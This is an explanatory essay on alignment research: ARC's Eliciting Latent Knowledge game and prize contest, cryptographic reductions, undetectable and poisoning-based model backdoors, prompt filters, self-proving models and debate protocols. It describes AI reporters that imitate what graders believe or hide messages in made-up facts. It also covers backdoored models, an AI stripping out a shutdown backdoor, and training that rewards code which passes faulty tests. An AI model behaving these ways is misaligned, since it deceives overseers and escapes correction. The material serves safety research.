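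The breaker hasn't shown that training would produce the human simulator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says only that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. In the game, that uncertainty is enough to require the builder to either explain why training would avoid the human simulator or try something else.

So the builder looks for labels from somebody who knows more than the observer. A trusted operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of, numbered 1 to 100. The operator thinks of 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of those and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator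 gets it right.

The breaker replies with a reporter that uses human concepts but reasons much more thoroughly than any observer. It checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. Perfect reasoning would take too much computation, so the breaker assumes only that the reporter does the best it can. The reporter then makes mistakes only where the predictor also missed the operator's trick. The direct translator is wrong in those cases too, so the training data again can't distinguish the two. Later, the AI corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, by exploiting transistor physics that no human understands. Better reasoning with human concepts won't detect this, so the reporter reports that nothing is wrong.

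In the third round, the builder tries to improve the human concepts. AI assistants propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, until the operator can carry out and label tricks that no unaided person would understand. These assistants might themselves be dishonest, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes they aren't, to see whether any problem would remain.

They think one would, because gradient descent may be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than science. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the predictions, while science proceeds by changes that people understand, and there is no particular reason for the two to cost the same. For example, training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could well cost much less than training a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a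 solution that adds only a little to the cost of training the AI. On that budget, human understanding may stop short of the predictor's, and a reporter that reasons with the best human understanding the budget allows would pass every test in training and still miss tricks that require a better understanding to detect.

The human simulator counterexample requires only that a bad reporter be possible, but this last one also requires an assumption about how many resources the extra science would take, which nobody had measured. A developer willing to spend those resources could avoid the problem, but the builder still loses because ARC requires a competitive solution.

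After another attempt to get better training data, the builder turns to penalising features of the bad reporter, the human simulator. One such feature may be that it answers later than the honest reporter, the direct translator. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a clue that appears on camera an hour later. The predictor computes the theft before the clue, so the direct translator can answer at that point, while the human simulator also needs the later calculation to determine whether people will notice. The builder therefore penalises reporters that depend on the later parts of the predictor's calculation. The breaker responds with a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is now settled before the diamond's fate is, so a reporter trained to answer early reports that belief even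 when it is mistaken.

### A test case nobody expects

The authors don't think that a trained AI will reason with one big Bayes net. They expect something messy, with rules of thumb, different methods for different situations, and perhaps algorithms that nobody has thought of. But a predictor that uses a Bayes net is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. They write that "our training strategy is not allowed to fail" in that case, however unlikely it is.

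They also give reasons that don't depend on this rule. Parts of a messy predictor would probably do something like Bayes-net inference, and a strategy would meet the same difficulty there. Like Christiano in his earlier essay, they would be surprised if a strategy succeeded with messy predictors but failed with this tidy one. They say they tried several other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them.

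Only the breaker may use the Bayes-net simplification. A strategy that works only for Bayes nets doesn't solve the problem. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the center's own strategies don't rely on the Bayes-net case. Its researchers also considered other cases, such as a predictor that makes logical deductions from premises supplied by a neural network.

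### What counts as plausible

In a comment on *My research methodology*, the researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he can tell that a story of failure is compelling enough for him to go back to looking for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible".

The essay includes a story about imitative generalisation that Christiano did prove implausible. Imitative generalisation searches for a description of the world that people can understand and use to predict the data. They then don't have to trust an incomprehensible model. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its data directly off the simulated atoms in a computer. For people to predict the same data, their description must include all the atoms. Explaining how atoms make up a camera or a person would make the description longer without improving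 any prediction, so the search would leave that out. People could then use the description to predict the video perfectly, but not to find out whether anyone has hacked the camera.

The story is impossible as told, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. Christiano allowed himself "a temporary sigh of relief" and then repaired the story. In the new version, the AI has to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but its model could still be lower-level than the human one, or simply alien to it, and people would face the same difficulty. He concluded that something like this could probably happen, so the contradiction ruled out one version of the story but did not make the algorithm any safer.

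When a failure story conflicts with an assumption about the world that Christiano would be happy to rely on, he states the assumption and discards every story that violates it. This leaves a record of what the eventual algorithm depends on. If the stories accumulate and no algorithm survives them, he tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he also counts as a win.

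The comment that contrasted this approach with a typical-case standard placed both on a scale of five, from naive to what security engineers call a security mindset:

| Standard | When the researcher is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical case | After a hard search, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
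| Ordinary paranoia | Nobody can think of a failure that is logically and physically possible |
| Security mindset | There is also a written argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely true |

The commenter thought Christiano was using the worst-case standard but wondered whether a loose enough meaning of "plausible" would make it the same as ordinary paranoia. Christiano saw little difference between the two and felt no need to draw a firm line, since the remaining failures should become less plausible as the work goes on. He thought of the security mindset as a later stopping point for the same method. A researcher who has searched for a long time without finding a failure story can start asking why there can't be one, though Christiano expected experiments to replace much of the theory by then. The ELK report defends the Bayes-net case on the grounds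 that it is neither inconsistent nor physically impossible, which is almost exactly the commenter's definition of ordinary paranoia.

### A contest with 197 entries

In January 2022 ARC opened the game to the public. Entrants played the builder and could win a prize without solving the problem. An entry earned at least $5,000 if the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it, and an especially promising new idea could earn $50,000. ARC listed nine features of the world that its existing counterexamples relied on. For example, the predictor's net might be arbitrarily large, and tampering might leave no trace that any later action could reveal. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features, or explain why some of them couldn't occur together.

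The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the judges hadn't expected so many people to arrive at the same ideas.

Judges had to decide whether defeating an entry required a new pessimistic assumption. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If the camera shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there, the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, but the direct translator doesn't. However, a bad reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video, so its answers vary a great deal but have nothing to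 do with the truth. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries got honourable mentions.

The largest group of prizes went to a more demanding idea, which was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI do some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random stories shouldn't help much, but a reporter could hide useful information in the wording of false answers. The judges thought a reporter could nearly always do this, so they gave only an honourable mention to an entry that failed this way.

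Other entrants tried to close the channel by stripping out differences in wording, or by allowing only a few answers and checking that they were consistent. To defeat these proposals, the breaker needed a reporter that hides its message in the facts it makes up, for example about events on the dark side of the moon. An entrant can rule out questions about the moon, but any case of suspected tampering leaves many other facts that people can't check. The judges weren't sure that a reporter could encode a message this way without an impractical amount of computation, so they had to assume that it could. They called this a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and awarded prizes.

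Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each new attempt, so the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator jumps from reporting a theft on each of the first nine to reporting a safe diamond on the tenth. To defeat a penalty on such jumps, the breaker assumed a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

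The judges admitted that many of these decisions were fuzzy and that their standards shifted halfway through. The prizes still give a rough ranking of strategies by how much the breaker had to assume, but they don't show how often any strategy would work. If, for illustration, each of the nine listed features independently had an even chance of being true of a real AI, all nine would hold in about one case in 500. A strategy that failed only in that case would nearly always succeed, but it would still lose the game. The real chances are unknown, the features probably tend to occur together, and many strategies fail with only one or two of them. ARC told entrants that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

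### ELK since 2021

The ELK report came out in December 2021 and expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the worst-case problem can be solved, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how the researchers saw it.

By the deadline, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a plan but no solution. It planned to define precisely what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, find explanations of the behaviours that matter, and check whether a particular output happened for the reason the explanation gives. In the vault example, this would mean raising an alarm when the predicted video shows a diamond for any reason other than the usual one, that the diamond is there. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano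 expected progress on defining and checking explanations within six months, but had no simple argument for why finding them should be feasible.

That step was still a problem in 2025, when David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC for a little more than a year, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he had become sceptical. An algorithm that looks for explanations must allocate a limited budget across parts of a model's behaviour. Matolcsi thought that nothing interesting could be explained without solving this allocation problem, and that nobody knew how to solve it. ARC still pursues mechanistic explanations, which its executive director calls "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

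*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that supports the breaker's opening move. It represents the AI, its surroundings and the person grading its answers in a diagram of causes and effects. An answer counts as honest if it reports what the AI considers most probable. The paper generalises the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the grader would believe. It proves that if the grader makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. If the grader is perfect in training but would make mistakes in some other situation, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method does not favour some AIs over others that do equally well.

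The proviso still allows the builder to use methods that favour one AI over another because of how it works inside, and ARC had told entrants that they would probably need such methods. The theorem also gives no probability that training goes wrong. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution to ELK, and they assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. That assumption sets aside the mismatch between human and machine concepts, which caused ARC most of its trouble in the later rounds.

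Other researchers now use the name ELK for experimental work. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises ELK as a search for patterns inside a model that track the truth even when the model's answers don't. It describes an experiment in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could still often recover the right answer. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they could measure how often the method worked, which isn't possible in an argument about the vault. But this required questions that people can answer, so a classifier that had learned to track what people believe would have passed the same test.

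The game can also anticipate a weakness in a new method. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements of varying quality, tells it the quality of each one, and then asks it to perform for an ideal judge. Entrants in ARC's contest proposed much the same thing four years earlier. The judges objected that the simplest way to do well in training may be to learn how the data were produced. No real process has produced data from an ideal judge, so a model that had learned this might do anything when asked to perform for an ideal judge. This is a good reason not to treat the method as a guarantee, but experiments are needed to find out whether it usually makes models more honest.

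### Does the game lead researchers into a corner?

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski recommended the game for other problems and described it as cooperative. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, and each guards against different mistakes. A good breaker looks for the counterexample that eliminates as many similar plans as possible. A fussy technical objection is therefore encouraging, because a breaker who thought the whole approach hopeless should have raised a broader one.

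Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are searching a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem. Turner's example was a network that first learns from a large amount of ordinary data and is then rewarded for approaching diamonds. A breaker objects that the network might come to care about the reward process itself and try to manipulate it. Turner conjectured that the network would start with a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training. If the first rewards taught it to use that concept in its decisions, it would already be earning the reward, and further training would do little to make it care about anything else.

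Turner accepted that this might be wrong, but objected to how researchers respond to the breaker's story. They conclude that simple reward training can't work and start designing elaborate schemes to get around the problem, when they could be asking under what conditions a network would come to model its own training. Turner suggested an experiment to find the concepts that drive the network's decisions before the rewards begin, then watch which ones the rewards strengthen. It makes little sense to abandon a scheme over a doubt that research could remove, though people would be right to count every doubt against it if they had to commit to it tomorrow.

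Demski answered that the rules already allow for this. The builder can respond to a counterexample with arguments like Turner's, or, if the counterexample rests on a testable assumption, by testing it. The builder can also argue for a conclusion that is only probable. Suppose a plan depends on at least one of several coins landing heads, and the breaker points out that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance is small enough to ignore. Demski suspected that Turner was describing a bad habit of treating counterexamples as decisive and never returning to dropped ideas.

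Turner largely agreed. Turner sketched an exchange in which the builder defends simple reward training and the breaker responds with narrower and narrower worries, and said that a game played like that seemed productive. Turner had been criticizing the game as people usually play it, based on an imperfect memory of how they do.

But Demski's defence fits Demski's version of the game better than ARC's. In the ELK report, the builder can't save a strategy by showing that the breaker's case has one chance in a billion, because the strategy has to work however unlikely the case is. Under that rule, an experiment on today's networks can help the builder only by showing that something is impossible, which experiments rarely do. Turner's complaint therefore applies almost fully to ARC's game. ARC accepts this limitation because it wants a method that doesn't depend on forecasts about what networks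 will learn. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on in parallel.

Turner and Demski still disagreed about how much experiments could settle. Demski admitted to a bias against them, because it is hard to tell from small networks whether large ones will behave the same way. A small network may well not model its own training, but Demski thought that a large enough one would by chance contain the beginnings of such a model, alongside the beginnings of what its developers want, and that training would then have to favour one over the other. Turner expected the earliest and simplest features to steer everything that came later, and objected that Demski's argument would count against any training objective, even a perfect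 one. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded networks that model their own training would mostly remove the worry. As far as Demski knew, people had looked for one without success.

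## Cryptographic arguments: reductions and proofs that hold against any opponent

A builder in ARC's game answers one failure story at a time, and the next story may need a different answer. Cryptographers can sometimes answer every attack at once, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. They use a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on a system into a solution to a problem people believe is hard, so if the problem really is hard, no attack succeeds.

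One of the simplest reductions concerns square roots. Let N be the product of two large primes that the designer keeps secret. Anybody can square a number modulo N, which means squaring it, dividing by N and keeping the remainder. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed encrypting a message by squaring it modulo N, so an eavesdropper must take a square root modulo N to read it. Rabin proved that anyone who can take these square roots can also find the two primes.

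Take N = 77, and suppose somebody has a machine that takes square roots modulo 77. We can use it to factor 77 as follows:

1. Pick a number at random, say 10, and keep it secret.
2. Square it. 10² is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Submit 23 to the machine.
3. The machine returns some number whose square also leaves a remainder of 23. Suppose it returns 45.
4. Subtract to get 45 − 10 = 35, and find the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77. It is 7, so 77 = 7 × 11.

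This works because 45² and 10² leave the same remainder when divided by 77, so 77 divides 45² − 10², which equals (45 − 10) × (45 + 10), or 35 × 55. But 77 divides neither 35 nor 55, so one of its primes divides 35 and the other divides 55. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

23 has four square roots modulo 77: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the machine returns 32, we get the factor 11 instead. If it returns 10 or 67, we learn nothing and have to try again with another number. However the machine is built, it can't make a useless root more likely, because it receives only 23, and we were equally likely to have started from any of the four. Each attempt therefore has an even chance of success, and twenty attempts all fail about once in a million times.

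This argument holds however the machine works, whether it contains a clever algorithm, a neural network or an enormous table of answers. It does depend on limited computing power, since an attacker with enough time can factor N by trying every possible divisor. Shannon's strongest results about secrecy hold without such a limit, but they require a secret key as long as the message.

### Any attacker, but random numbers

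A reduction covers the worst case over attackers within the threat model, but not over the numbers they attack, which are chosen at random. Anyone can find a factor of an even number immediately, and some other kinds of number are nearly as easy to factor. The designer therefore picks two large primes at random and assumes that no efficient method can factor their product, except with a tiny probability. It wouldn't be enough to know that some numbers are hard to factor, because a method that failed on those might still work on nearly all the numbers that people use.

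For a fixed N, a machine that works for only some squares is almost as useful as one that works for all of them, because we can disguise a square by multiplying it by the square of a random number. Suppose N is 77 and we want a root of 23. If the random number is 2, we submit 23 × 4 = 92, which is 15 modulo 77. If the machine returns 20, we divide by 2 and get 10, a root of 23. The disguised number is equally likely to be any of the squares in question, so if the machine can handle just 1% of them, we need about 100 attempts on average.

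Nobody knows a similar way to disguise N itself, but cryptographers have one for certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Anyone who could solve random instances of these problems could also solve the hardest instances, so it is enough to assume that the hardest ones are hard.

A designer who picks the primes can make sure they are random. Alignment researchers rarely have such control over the cases their arguments have to cover.

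### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Reductions can also prove that a defence is impossible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks that the model is accurate on applications that Snoogle hasn't seen. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor. With a secret key, it can get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits, and it sells this service to applicants.

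Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can plant such a backdoor in any model. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, it can't feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original differ, unless it can forge digital signatures. For two training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The first method uses random Fourier features, and a test for its backdoor could be used to solve a lattice problem. The second trains a network with one hidden layer, and a test for its backdoor could be used to find a planted clique, which is a group of mutually connected points that somebody has hidden in a random graph.

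Undetectable backdoors make it hard to certify a finished model as robust. Suppose a training algorithm produces models that nobody can fool with a small change to the input. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that algorithm, the trainer can instead produce a model that it can fool by slightly changing any input, and no efficient test can tell the two kinds of model apart. The bank would do better to check the training process. Snoogle hides backdoors in the weights by tampering with the random numbers at the start of training, so the bank could supply those numbers and demand a proof that Snoogle used them. That works if Snoogle provides only computing power, but it is much harder if the bank is also paying for Snoogle's expertise in how to train.

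The theorems show that a trainer who wants such a model can produce one, but they give no reason to expect one from a trainer who picks the random numbers honestly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a common kind of attack can't produce one. In this attack, the only information about the backdoor that enters training is a set of labels marking which inputs should trigger bad behaviour.

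The proof is another reduction. Suppose that training on the labelled examples produces a model that reliably responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs. Then the training procedure has learned the rule for recognising triggers, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure to recover it. Poisoned labels therefore can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples.

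Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

The defender still needs examples of triggers, and a careful attacker can make those very hard to find. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. Still, the argument gives some reason to think that a trigger as hard to learn as a cipher is unlikely to get into a model by accident, because ordinary training also works by showing the model examples. The argument is less reassuring about a model that could devise such a trigger by its own reasoning, since that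 model wouldn't have to learn the rule from labeled examples.

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable doesn't establish that it gives an attacker any advantage. The 2022 paper on the lattice-based backdoor proved that nobody could detect it, but didn't analyse what an attacker could do without the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that the key holder gains no advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the backdoor provides.

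Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a different backdoor does give its owner an advantage, in networks of any depth that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that shrinks the input and stays fixed during training, the later layers must not stretch or squash differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer can then hide a secret vector in the network. Adding this vector to any input changes the input greatly, but the model treats the result as almost the same. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the model's internal representation of an ankle boot picture was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot picture.

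With enough shrinking, nobody can reliably detect this tampering, even with unlimited computing power. Nobody without the secret vector can efficiently find two inputs that the model treats as nearly that similar. But developers usually train the first layer of a large language model too, so the theorem doesn't apply to these models as they stand.

Honestly trained networks of this type must also contain pairs of distinct inputs that the model treats as almost identical, because the first layer maps a huge number of possible inputs into a smaller space. An attacker who didn't plant a pair has no feasible way to find one. Whether these pairs count as a security problem therefore depends on how much computation the threat model allows the adversary.

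Developers could use backdoors as well. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson imagines a secret phrase that shuts an AI down and that the AI can't find by examining its own weights. He points out that even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. The AI could wrap itself in a program that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown, or train a second AI that has the same goals but no backdoor. Nobody has yet satisfactorily defined a backdoor that an AI can remove only by giving up abilities it wants to keep.

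In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem about filters that check prompts before a model sees them. They show that, for some language models, no filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that there are puzzles nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. They construct these models for the proof and don't show that ordinary training produces them.

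### Models that prove their answers

Suppose a student asks a language model an algebra question and it answers 42. The model gets 90% of such questions right, but the student can't tell from that whether 42 is right. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the model to prove each answer to a verifier, a short program that people write by hand and can analyse mathematically. The verifier may query the model before accepting or rejecting the answer.

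A good verifier has two properties. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. Completeness means that an honest prover gets true claims accepted. If F(x) is the correct answer to question x, soundness requires that

Pr[the verifier accepts y] ≤ s, for every prover, every x and every y ≠ F(x)

where s is a small number. The prover may know exactly how the verifier works and have unlimited computing power. Nobody has to know why the model gave a wrong answer, or whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

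We can't expect a trained model to match the ideal honest prover on every question, so Amit and colleagues measure how often the verifier accepts the model's answers to questions drawn from a given distribution. If the verifier accepts a share β of the answers, at least a share β − s of all its answers must be correct. The verifier's guarantee holds in the worst case, while the model's holds only on average over that distribution, so a poor model can waste the student's time but can rarely get a wrong answer past the verifier.

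The longer version of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), tests this on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 77 and 35 is 7, the model only has to give the numbers 1 and −2. The verifier checks that 7 divides both 77 and 35, and that 1 × 77 − 2 × 35 = 7. Any number that divides both 77 and 35 also divides 1 × 77 − 2 × 35, so it must divide 7 and can't be larger than 7. A wrong answer always fails one of these checks, so here s is zero and the proof of soundness needs no unproved assumption.

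Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000. They tested it on 1,000 pairs that weren't in the training data:

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Answers and finished proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
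| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Reinforcement learning rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted, so it needed no further example proofs, but it took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for the other proof-training methods. (The paper's text reports a rise from 40% to 79.3%, which differs slightly from the figures in the table.) The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm. They helped even on pairs that needed more steps than the training examples included, so the model had learned more than to copy them out.

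The model that learned only from finished proofs answered correctly 98.8% of the time but could prove only 60.3% of its answers. The verifier rejected the other 39.7%, nearly all of which were correct. When a model also learned from intermediate steps, the verifier rejected only 4% of its answers, about a third of which were wrong. The verifier gave the same protection against false answers in both cases, but the second model was far more useful.

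It has since become common to train language models by rewarding them when a program accepts their answers. But the program isn't necessarily sound. A set of software tests, for instance, may accept faulty code, and training may then reward the model for writing it.

It also isn't clear how to extend the method beyond tasks with a formal definition of a correct answer. The experiment needed a dedicated verifier and model for a single arithmetic operation. Most of the problem may be stating formally what we want from an AI. Aaronson notes that the famous theorems about interactive proofs all assume a mathematical statement to verify, and asks how anyone would write down "this AI will be nice and will do what I want".

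### Debate with a dishonest opponent

Debate is an attempt to use human judgement in place of a formal definition. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018. Two AIs argue in front of a person, and training rewards whichever one the person believes. If one lies, the other has to expose the lie in a way the person can follow.

For example, one AI writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns the wrong value. The author defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the person can check without understanding the rest of the program. If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds narrow a disagreement about a million-step calculation to a single step.

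But the honest debater has to know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that, in experiments with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Factoring gives an example. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and suppose the dishonest debater claims that N is prime. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows N is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater then divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If the honest debater could always pick a range that contains a factor, then do the same with ten smaller ranges within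 it, and so on, they could factor N. The difficulty of factoring, which protects Rabin's messages, therefore also prevents the honest debater from reliably identifying a false claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. The prover answers the question and breaks the argument into a few subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, separately and in combination. The prover then picks one subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of an error or inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities, with a larger reward for a larger error.

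In the factoring example, suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the ten claims is false. The estimator can be certain of this and still give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't locate the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, and the estimator's probability will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake the same way in the next round, the error will be only about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

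To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a regret bound similar to the one for Hedge. They start with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. Whenever the prover can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to remove that advantage. The regret bound limits how many adjustments are needed, however cleverly the prover looks for errors. The resulting estimator does only moderately more computation than the prover if each step has few subclaims. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

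Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good estimator exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

For an honest prover, we must also assume that it can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about individual subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

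Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a 100-step mathematical proof, one wrong step is enough to undermine the conclusion, so ρ is 100. Someone who is 99% sure of each step may still be certain that one of them is wrong.

Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If an argument has ten subclaims at each of five levels, and the opponent picks at random which one to examine, finding one hidden mistake would take about 100,000 debates. With ρ equal to 4, the new rules need on the order of 1,000 debates to give a useful signal.

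A prover that is right may still lose if it can find only unstable arguments. The rules err towards rejecting true answers, as the verifier for greatest common divisors did. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in each debate. It covers any strategy the prover might use, but soundness is an average over questions from a given distribution, and the rewards only tend to favour the truth. The theorem doesn't protect against systematic mistakes people make in judging the final claims either.

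### Can a proof of security mislead?

The first version of the debate paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, and the proof didn't work with that definition. Three of the authors found the problem and replaced the definition, as the July 2026 revision explains. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had warned in 2004 that proofs of security can give false confidence. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, they argued that theorems and proofs are "often of limited relevance" to cryptography and often lead to papers that are "confusing and misleading". But they found that in some cases the formal argument agreed with common sense.

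A correct security proof can fail to protect anyone if the attacker can do more than its threat model allows. For example, the reduction for Rabin's scheme shows that reading messages is as hard as factoring N for someone who only listens. But an attacker who can persuade the key's owner to decrypt a few numbers and reveal the results can break the scheme completely. The attacker squares a random number, asks the owner to decrypt the square, and has an even chance of finding the secret primes. This is the same calculation that the reduction uses to prove the scheme secure, with the owner in place of the machine that takes square roots.

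Koblitz and Menezes review fifteen years of such criticism in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. They discuss protocols whose designers described them incompletely, including Bluetooth, and security definitions that leave out things real attackers can observe. One example is a side channel, which is information that leaks from the physical device, such as how long it takes to decrypt a message. If a definition treats decryption as a single step that takes no time, a proof based on it can't rule out a timing attack.

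Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory they criticised, called their claims "utterly wrong" in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He said that their article rested on philosophical flaws and misconceptions about a quarter-century of research. Other theorists were more sympathetic. Richard Lipton, in *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), thought that Koblitz had "made some serious points". Lipton recalled a researcher who was trying to prove that an operating system leaked no information. Lipton showed that the researcher's formula for security was true of every possible function, so proving it would establish nothing about the system.

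The criticisms are mostly about the definition, the threat model and the implementation, rather than the proof itself. They don't show that designers would do better without a proof. Without one, the owner of a Rabin key might never have written down the assumption that the attacker only listens, and it would be harder to see that decrypting strangers' numbers is dangerous. But the criticisms are more serious for alignment than for cryptography. Cryptographers have spent decades correcting their definitions of secrecy after real attacks, whereas alignment researchers have no agreed definition of an AI that does what people want.

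### If the hard problems turn out to be easy

Nobody has proved that factoring or any of the other problems in these reductions is hard. People believe they are hard because many capable researchers have tried to solve them and failed. Those failures are evidence about the attempts so far, and AI is now making many more.

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) describes one way to use language models to find attacks on ciphers and other cryptographic schemes. The models often make mistakes in long written probability arguments, and people then have to check dozens of pages by hand. The paper's method is to give the models a weakened version of a scheme and a fixed computing budget, and ask for an attack that is practical to run. If the attack works, its output confirms the reasoning, so no one has to check every line. The researchers then move up to stronger versions.

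In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks hadn't compromised any standardised cryptographic method and weren't expected to. If that changed, the consequences would depend on which problem had become easy. Suppose somebody found a practical way to break 1,024-bit RSA encryption by factoring its keys, which are products of two primes, like Rabin's N.

This would matter to anyone still using keys of that length, but it wouldn't show that factoring remains feasible as keys get longer. It also wouldn't undermine the theorem about backdoors that rely on digital signatures, because that theorem doesn't require RSA signatures. The filter theorem is more closely connected to RSA, since one proposal for building its puzzles uses products of two primes, but there are others.

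A fast method for solving lattice problems would affect more of these results, because two of the backdoor constructions rely on those problems being hard. The table lists what each result requires.

| Result | What must be hard | If it turned out to be easy |
|---|---|---|
| Rabin's encryption | Factoring a random N | Eavesdroppers could read messages |
| Backdoors hidden from people who can only query the model | Forging digital signatures | The proof would fail, and a test for the backdoor might exist |
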